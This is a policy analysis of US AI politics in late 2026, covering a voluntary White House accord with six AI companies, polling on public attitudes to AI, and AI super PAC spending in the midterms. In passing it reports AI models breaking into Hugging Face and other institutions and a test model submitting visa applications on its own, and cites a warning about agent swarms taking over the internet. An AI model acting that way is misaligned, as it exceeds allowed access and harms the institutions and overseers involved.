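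During the summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and compromised a range of other institutions around the world. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Coxon's safety warnings spread quickly through Washington. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, credits the resignation with sparking the new interest in AI reform, and reports Sacks's suggestion that somebody had "orchestrated" it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown the same month. Finley (2026), in *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*, summarizes its most alarming claim, that without a slowdown, AI might within six to twelve months be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

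Trump's first response was hostile. On September 14 he put fear of AI on a list of "hoaxes" that included the Russia investigation and climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) collects the posts. The following weekend Trump announced an "AI Force," which surprised advisers. Curi's sources expected its leader to be someone who could run a rebranding effort for AI. Meanwhile, Trump's allies set out to make Amodei the face of "doomerism" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*).

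On September 27, Trump said he was having dinner with Amodei. Two days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX, signed the one-page accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It also describes a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start." Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests that he saw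 no need for the government to go further.

The accord had no dates, but the task force set some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. These pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

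The closest comparison is Biden's October 2023 order, which legally required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government. At the end of 2026, after a far more alarming year, the White House has a set of promises. These include measures that the order did not, such as outside audits and board oversight. But safety advocates want binding safeguards, and Washington gave them more of those in 2023.

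The task force, now called the Super Intelligence Force, has been stricter than its origins suggested. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders warning companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its vice chairs, defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for labs to warn the government early about hacks and other failures. According to a White House account, however, members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

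### Whether any advocates are insiders again

Attendance at official meetings is one sign of who is an insider. At the December meeting, officials met with the six companies. Neither Stan's account nor The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* mentions a nonprofit among the participants. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk, and Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the President's science council got the job. Sacks co-chairs that council, whose members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, was the first employee of Andreessen's firm.

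The report will cover three areas, including "model control and accountability," the subject that worries safety advocates most. But people who have opposed strict rules will do much of the analysis.

Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expected the administration to go further in the same direction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicted that it would let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Nguyen argued that nobody would trust the companies to define safety on their own, and proposed that public-interest groups advise on the standards and be able to appeal to a government overseer if the companies ignored them. In October 2026, a formal role for such groups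 was still only a proposal.

Some evaluators have got further inside the companies than advocates have in government. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. This counts as access if executives act on the evaluators' findings, and it is more than most advocates had in 2023, when a typical success was a meeting or a briefing. But the companies could presumably withdraw it. Evaluators also have a narrower job than advocates, since they report what a model can do and leave others to argue about what the law should be.

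Groups without that kind of technical role are mostly still outsiders. The Center for AI Safety organized the 2023 open letter on extinction risk from AI. Its October 2026 newsletter, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), covered the accord and the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. The center would have less need for a public movement if it expected the White House to listen.

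### What brought the accord about

Growing capabilities, the summer's incidents and public pressure could each have influenced the White House, and the order of events helps a little to separate their effects.

Officials considered pre-release reviews in May because of what Mythos could do, before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. But Sacks and the companies weakened that plan within weeks. Concern about a model's capabilities was apparently not enough to overcome industry opposition.

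The incidents had the clearest influence on the accord's content. The Jerusalem Post quotes the commitment to controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," and OpenAI's models had just accessed systems in such ways. The deadlines don't cover jobs, children or data centers, which an accord written mainly to please voters would probably have addressed. Basu also presents the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

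The incidents explain the timing less well. OpenAI was already responding to the break-in when it asked California for a tougher law in August, but the accord came only at the end of September. That was about three weeks after Coxon's warnings reached Washington and five weeks before the midterm elections. In those three weeks Trump went from dismissing the fears as a hoax, to saying that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely, to signing an agreement with it. Public attention is the most likely reason for the hurry. Curi's reporting that Trump wanted to shift the safety debate to economics also suggests that the White House thought the existing debate was going badly.

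The companies also had their own reasons to sign. The accord encourages them to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, which Nguyen calls an overlooked concession. For companies that wanted to write the rules themselves, a one-page pledge was an easy way to respond to public alarm.

The evidence therefore supports only a limited claim for public pressure. It probably hastened a response whose content was shaped by the incidents, and much of the pressure came from people who worked at the labs. Coxon and Amodei were insiders who took what they knew to a larger audience, and the recent break-in made them easier to believe. The protest groups may have helped prepare that audience, but none of these events depended on them.

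### Which side Anthropic is on

Amodei's role makes it hard to say which side is weaker. Basu calls him the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development. According to the same article, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The company also makes political donations. If a company that large counts as a safety advocate, the advocates are no longer just a few nonprofits opposing an industry.

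But wealth has not made Anthropic a secure insider. In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, after Amodei refused to drop concerns that the military might use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Finley reports that an appeals court rejected the company's challenge on September 25, two days before the dinner. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models at the time the company had the president's attention at the dinner.

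Whether a wider conflict helps safety advocates can depend on whether Anthropic is counted among them. In the earlier numerical example, newcomers raised the advocates' share from 10% to 11% when industry did not respond. If 30 of industry's 90 units belong to Anthropic and are counted with the advocates' 10 instead, the advocates' side starts with 40%. After the same 100 units of newcomers arrive, 12 of them behind the advocates' proposals, that side has 52 of 200 units, or 26%.

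Anthropic supports some of the advocates' proposals and not others. It has let METR's staff in and promised to hire an auditor, so it is probably on the advocates' side on audits. On licensing, it sided with their opponents in 2023, when its co-founder Jack Clark objected that a licensing regime "looks like picking winners." Protesters from Stop the AI Race have also targeted Anthropic, taking their demand for a conditional pause to its office in March 2026, six months before Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

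## What the public thinks of AI and how much it weighs in voting

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, but very few name it as the issue they care about most. To gain from wider public conflict, advocates need people who will act on their agreement, and polls measure agreement far better than action.

### Opinions of AI in the fall of 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91% of Americans want guardrails on AI. Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 adults on September 24–27, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). By then, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

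Quinnipiac also asked respondents to choose among four views on the pace of development. Thirty percent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. The first position comes close to the testing before release that many advocates want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Penta's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026) reports a gap of only 12 points between the parties on requiring a safety review before release.

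The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on almost the same days. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that much weight to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The result on China is bad for AI companies, which have relied heavily on that argument.

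In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Trust in government was also low. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

People worry about jobs in nearly every poll. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 71% of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who pictures self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

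Some of these opinions predate the summer's incidents. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Worry about AI's environmental impact has grown faster. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier.

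### Why agreement with a policy predicts little

Some of these questions are hard to disagree with. Almost nobody opposes keeping AI under human control, and an executive at an AI company could agree without giving anything up. The phrase "independent safety standards" is also appealing. Quinnipiac did better than many pollsters by mentioning a drawback, slower development, but most respondents would hardly notice it. Support would probably be lower if the question mentioned higher prices or China taking the lead in AI, but the poll doesn't measure how much lower.

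AP-NORC's respondents also did not have to choose between goals. They could call every goal highly important, and most rated human control, workers, the environment and economic growth that way. A legislator voting on a bill that holds back new models for six months of testing may have to choose between some of these.

Few people have had reason to compare licensing with audits or incident reports, so the 86% who supported standards may have had quite different arrangements in mind. David Sacks could cite the figure as support for the voluntary White House Accord, and Senator Sanders as support for a law.

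People may give little weight even to a firm opinion when they vote. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters in an October Gallup poll called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress.

### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

AI's rank among voters' issues depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In Gallup's regular *Most Important Problem* series, people name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In a July survey reported in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates to discuss. For its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), Navigator Research had 1,500 likely voters in contested districts pick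 one priority for Congress from a list. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on October 8–12 which issues were among the most important to their vote, so they could name several.

| Survey (2026) | Form of answer | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–October | One's own words | Never above 1% | Government, 26% in October |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | One's own words, one issue | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
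| Navigator Research, May | One choice from a list | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes, October | Several choices allowed | 35% | Economy, 85% |

In October, AI scored at most 1% on Gallup's question, where the nearest category is "advancement of computers/technology," and 35% on AP-NORC's. The gap reflects a difference between the questions, not a change in public opinion. Gallup's counts only people who put AI above everything else, while AP-NORC's also counts people who put it fifth or sixth.

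A campaign that quotes only the 35% exaggerates public concern about AI, but the 1% can understate it. Only 2% of Navigator's respondents made the conflict with Iran their top priority in May, yet 64% of AP-NORC's named the Iran war among their most important issues in October. Some of that difference may be real growth in concern, but few politicians would treat a war as irrelevant because it rarely came first on a list. However, AI trailed well behind Iran and health care even on AP-NORC's broader question.

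There was no sign that AI became more important to voters late in the campaign. In late October, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. On November 3, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

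AI's standing in Gallup's series barely moved between April and October, despite the summer's incidents and the warnings in September. One reason may be that voters saw little difference between the parties on AI. Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with in 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% said neither. The next highest share was 33%, on the budget deficit. Voters who care about AI but can't tell the candidates apart on it have to decide on something else.

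AI may therefore matter more to voters once candidates take clear positions. Data centers were a campaign issue in Ohio's Senate race, and an exit poll by CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed building them locally backed the winner, Sherrod Brown, though many of these voters may have preferred a Democrat anyway.

### Extinction and loss of control among other worries

When Quinnipiac asked directly about human survival in a September poll, 73% of people were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it, including 38% who were very concerned. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing it. Safety advocates fear both, and a pandemic engineered with AI's help would be an example of the first. The result suggests that a campaign about misuse would start with more sympathy than one about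 rogue machines.

The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% were concerned about loss of control, in Seismic's survey and others. So when asked about each risk separately, about as many people are concerned about extinction and loss of control as about everyday harms. But people in the Seismic survey ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

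### Which messages move people

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction do not mobilize the public, but warnings about concrete harms can. They say this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives. Most of the research behind these claims is about other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising, so it makes the argument plausible but does not settle it.

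They also point to internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 open letter on extinction risk and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the news reported the suicide of Adam Raine, the teenager after whom California later named its chatbot law.

Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, each respondent therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling much more often than as the least.

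Of the six themes, jobs ranked first. The theme of children also did well, and its three messages scored most consistently. Weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. Even among people aged 18 to 24, it ranked only fourth.

This is decent evidence about which messages people prefer, but it has several limits:

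- Nobody had to do anything. The aim was to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but the test recorded only their choices on a screen.
- The scores are relative. Some theme had to come last, and a message can lose to one about jobs and still persuade people.
- Three messages are a small sample of what a campaign could say about extinction. A single unpopular message, about AI as a therapist, was enough to drag down the average for mental health.
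- Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, and their coauthors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and a think tank. People who design campaigns have an interest in finding that a better-designed one would work. On the other hand, they fear extinction themselves, so this was not the result that would have flattered their own convictions.

People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. This complicates the recommended strategy, because jobs, the theme that won the message test, may be poor at producing political action.

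The best evidence on the other side is observational. Amodei and Coxon both warned of catastrophe in September 2026, and the attention they drew probably hastened the White House Accord.

Judging by Gallup's series, their warnings had much less effect on how ordinary voters rank issues. A warning can frighten a few hundred influential people without changing what most voters consider when they vote.

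Trippenbach and colleagues also give a reason why warnings of catastrophe might work better now than in 2025. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect opinion, and they suggest this was because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a real break-in by AI agents should make loss of control easier to imagine. Their test took place nine months before OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, so existential risk might not finish last if someone repeated the test today.

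### A sympathetic audience that may not act

The public leans toward the advocates' position. Even after a generous allowance for question wording that inflates support, far more Americans want stricter rules than oppose them. The case that they care enough to act is much weaker. Most of the people who tell Quinnipiac they want safety standards will probably never attend a hearing or change their vote over the issue.

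A small committed group can still matter in a close race. Suppose 300,000 people vote and 1% decide on AI alone. If those 3,000 would otherwise have split evenly, but 80% back the candidate who favors guardrails, that candidate's margin improves by 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. This shift depends on the candidates visibly disagreeing about AI, and in July most Americans agreed with neither party on the issue.

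Mobilizing people through concerns about jobs and children could draw a larger crowd, but that crowd might be less useful to safety advocates. In the earlier example, 100 units of newcomers raised the advocates' share only from 10% to 11%. Suppose a campaign about catastrophe attracts just 20 units, again with 60% opposed to industry, but four-fifths of the opponents' pressure supports the advocates' proposals, rather than a fifth. If industry doesn't respond, the advocates' share rises to about 16%. These numbers are also invented, but the example illustrates that the message with the widest appeal need not be the best one for winning precise safeguards. A larger crowd would still be better for blocking a bad bill. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, but their experiment did not test this.

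Politicians' expectations about voters matter as much as voters' actual priorities. Only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in April for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. In a ChinaTalk interview before the midterms, Anton Leicht predicted that many politicians would avoid taking a position on AI until they had seen post-election polling, and would then feel compelled to act in 2027. He also thought a small, concentrated wave of layoffs could make AI a major issue almost overnight, because both parties would have reasons to amplify it. In that case, the public would get involved mainly to protect jobs.

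## How AI super PACs spend and what the 2026 elections showed

Politicians can see how much money the AI industry has, even if they can't tell how many votes they will lose over AI. By August 2026, AI-focused political committees had raised $107 million for federal races, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, copied the method the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to make members of Congress nervous about opposing crypto. In November 2026, most of the AI money in close races went to candidates who lost. This is limited evidence against the method, because the network mostly avoided close races and it was a bad year for Republicans.

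### The method and where it came from

The method has five steps:

1. Raise a very large fund, well before the election.
2. Announce the total, so that politicians know about it while they are still deciding what to support.
3. Choose one well-known opponent and spend heavily to defeat them.
4. Give smaller sums to candidates of both parties who are almost certain to win. This rewards friends and produces an impressive win rate.
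5. Let other politicians draw the lesson. Most of them will never face an attack, but any of them could be next.

Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the crypto industry, set the pattern in 2024. According to Fortune (2025), it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic. Brown was a Democrat in a state Trump won comfortably that year, so he might well have lost anyway. Fairshake quickly took credit, announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." The statement appears in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), by Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks both industries' political spending.

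White calls the fourth step a "back the winners" strategy. In 2024 Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, forecasts gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning. Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate that year and treated it as the voters' judgment.

Leading the Future followed this model closely. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

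That is more than the $107 million that the Arizona Capitol Times gives for all AI-focused PACs four months later. The announcement covered affiliated groups, some of which may not have been PACs, and it may have counted gifts that never arrived. Leading the Future had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, but they gave half of that (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) arrives at a higher total, over $180 million, by including Anthropic's money and groups that don't disclose their donors. The announced figure matters more than the amount received for the second step, because a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill can't check which pledges have been paid.

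### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Public First launched a few months later to counter it and favors stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and one that backs Republicans, so the same donors can promote a Trump loyalist in one district and an opponent of Trump in another.

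| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a related nonprofit |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

In February 2026, Anthropic announced its $20 million contribution to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines," according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that Public First Action could not use Anthropic's money on elections.

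If the nonprofit kept to that condition, other donors paid for the network's campaigning. Amodei's personal $1 million would cover less than a tenth of what Public First spent on one New York primary. But the condition probably limits the network less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that can pay its staff and lobbyists with Anthropic's money can ask its other donors to pay for elections.

OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to any super PAC and has no employee-funded PAC. Brockman said he had made his donation in a personal capacity. Some OpenAI employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in June Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. In July, some employees pledged a combined total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC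 that supports stronger rules.

Leading the Future is better understood as its investors' project than as OpenAI's. White told NPR that the antagonism between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Michigan Public, 2026). That was a fair description in June, but by October OpenAI was supporting stricter rules and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to distance the company from the investors behind the network.

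Its finances are also hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### Meta and Google in state races

Meta has put its money into state politics, funding super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California. It and Google also back another that focuses on California's legislature. The Tech Oversight Project, which has kept a library of AI super PACs' advertisements since June 2026, estimated in August that AI companies had put more than $20 million into state-level races. Most of it came from Meta and Google. The Arizona Capitol Times lists Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois and Ohio among the main states.

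This money is separate from the totals for Congress. It may also buy more influence per dollar, since state legislatures have written most of the binding rules on frontier AI and their seats usually cost much less to contest. But a state legislator can campaign against the spending. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money while running for the state Senate, and won, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports.

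### Why most of the advertisements leave out AI

Before the Texas Republican primaries in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress, that called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior." It came closest to mentioning AI when it referred to technology investment in Texas that would "defeat China," according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. In the Illinois primaries the same month, AI and crypto groups promised that their candidates would stand up to Trump and only occasionally alluded to their own industries, according to Fortune (2026).

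These examples are typical. By August the Tech Oversight Project's library held more than 175 advertisements, and most did not discuss AI as an issue.

An advertisement only has to help a candidate win, so it makes sense to talk about whatever moves voters most in that district. Hardly any voters rank AI as their top issue, and most of those who have a view want stricter rules, so praising light regulation would probably lose votes. The message about AI is meant for politicians, who can learn who paid from campaign filings and news reports. One conservative group, the Alliance for a Better Future, did promote AI directly in an advertisement in Kansas, where its candidate, Senator Roger Marshall, lost. The advertisement also warned that Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI for their own benefit.

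A win for a candidate backed by AI money therefore provides almost no evidence of what voters think of AI. Leaving AI out of the ads also doesn't keep the money secret. In Illinois, the industries' spending became a major controversy in the primaries, and Juliana Stratton won the Democratic nomination for the Senate even though Fairshake spent more than $10 million opposing her.

### The New York 12th District primary

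Leading the Future chose Alex Bores for the third step. As a member of the New York State Assembly, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran for the Democratic nomination for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to over $40 million. The larger figure, from Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, covers all outside spending for any candidate, and made this the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two AI networks. Sataua's figures for those networks add up to about $23.1 million, which is $1.8 million more, probably because the two reporters counted at different times or included different committees.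 If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, then Public First spent between $13.2 million and $15 million, so the safety side outspent its opponent by more than three to two.

It lost anyway. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future had kept Bores, a prominent critic, out of Congress, but the seat went to someone who may vote much as he would have. Public First had lost the candidate it most wanted. Adam Kovacevich of the technology coalition Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that the losing side had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and thought the group knew it had not caused the defeat. Bores later told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI." A defeated candidate has reason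 to want to believe this, but it may be true given how much money was spent in one district.

The safety advocate lost even though their side had more money, so the race is weak evidence that industry money can beat such candidates. It is also a reason to doubt that safety money will elect them.

It also changes an assumption in the earlier numerical example, where industry answered the newcomers with 50 units of extra strength and the advocates added nothing. The advocates' share fell from 10% to 8.8%. Suppose they now add strength D of their own, all of it behind their own proposals. Their share rises if

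(B + pqM + D) / (A + B + M + C + D) > s

Multiplying out as before gives

pqM + (1 − s)D > s(M + C)

With the earlier numbers, this is 12 + 0.9D > 15, so D only has to exceed 3.3. A side that starts with a tenth of the strength can hold its share by adding a fifteenth of what industry adds. Matching industry's 50 would raise the advocates to 72 units out of 300, or 24%, which is a large improvement but still far from a majority. The calculation also assumes that the donors want exactly what the advocates want, which is doubtful for a network that depends on people at Anthropic.

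### The retreat from close races

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Most of that spending came in the primaries, where the two main networks spent $50.7 million, more than two-fifths of it on Bores. In July Leading the Future was holding $31 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead. But by October 26 the group had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes WIRED's reporting, puts its final general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

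Sledge compared the filings with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told The Intercept they thought the PACs had realized how much the public disliked AI. That is plausible, but spending on safe seats is also the fourth step of the method, and a network that wants allies in both parties has a reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress.

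The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that favors data centers, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, by Sataua's count, or nearly $4.1 million by White's. White's figure includes a primary runoff, so neither total covers only the general election. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

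The table lists the two networks' main spending in competitive seats, based on Sataua's and White's accounts. Some of the money went to primaries that the network's candidate won before losing in November.

| Race | Network's bet | Spent | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1–4.8 million, with an allied group | Lost |
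| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000–310,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
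| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000–274,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |

In Florida, the networks took opposite sides, and the industry's candidate won. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, more than Leading the Future had spent for her. The Alliance for a Better Future also spent about $2 million in total backing Republicans who lost Senate races in Michigan, Iowa and Maine.

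### Crypto money in the totals

Some of the most striking spending figures from the midterms mainly reflect crypto money. White's headline total of $250 million covers both crypto and AI, and $170 million of it is from crypto. The morning after the election, White reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate. The AI spending in White's list of losses totals about $7 million, over half of it in South Carolina.

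The two industries also took different risks. White found that nearly three-quarters of their combined money went to competitive races, but Sledge put the share for AI alone at 5%. Ohio spending dominates White's figure, which is a badly misleading measure of AI groups' willingness to fight in close races.

Crypto's results show how safe seats inflate a win rate. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman pointed to wins in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. Any AI network that backs mostly safe incumbents can report a similar success rate, regardless of the results in races where its money might matter.

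Even in primaries, where both industries did best, their success rate was lower by dollars than by seats. White's *Election results*, an election-night count that again combines AI and crypto, covers 88 seats. The money had achieved its goal in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of the dollars had gone to the winning side.

### How much the results prove

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, similarly wrote that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories and that anger over data centers helped Democrats. Leading the Future was much quieter. It had not publicly celebrated Bores's defeat in June, and did not respond to The Intercept before the election.

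Public First's verdict goes too far, partly because its own record was mixed: it lost its biggest fight and backed losers in Florida and Alabama. Party also predicts the results in the table better than the source of the money does. The networks supported six Republicans, and only one won. They spent twice in ways that helped Democrats, and succeeded both times. Public First tries to build support for safeguards in both parties, so it was bound to back some Republicans in a year when doing so usually failed.

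Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country was a little over four points more Democratic than public polling had suggested. Graham lost by 4.4 points and Buckhout by about 3.3, so someone who chose those races from the polls might reasonably have expected to win or come very close. The national swing could explain both defeats without any backlash against AI money.

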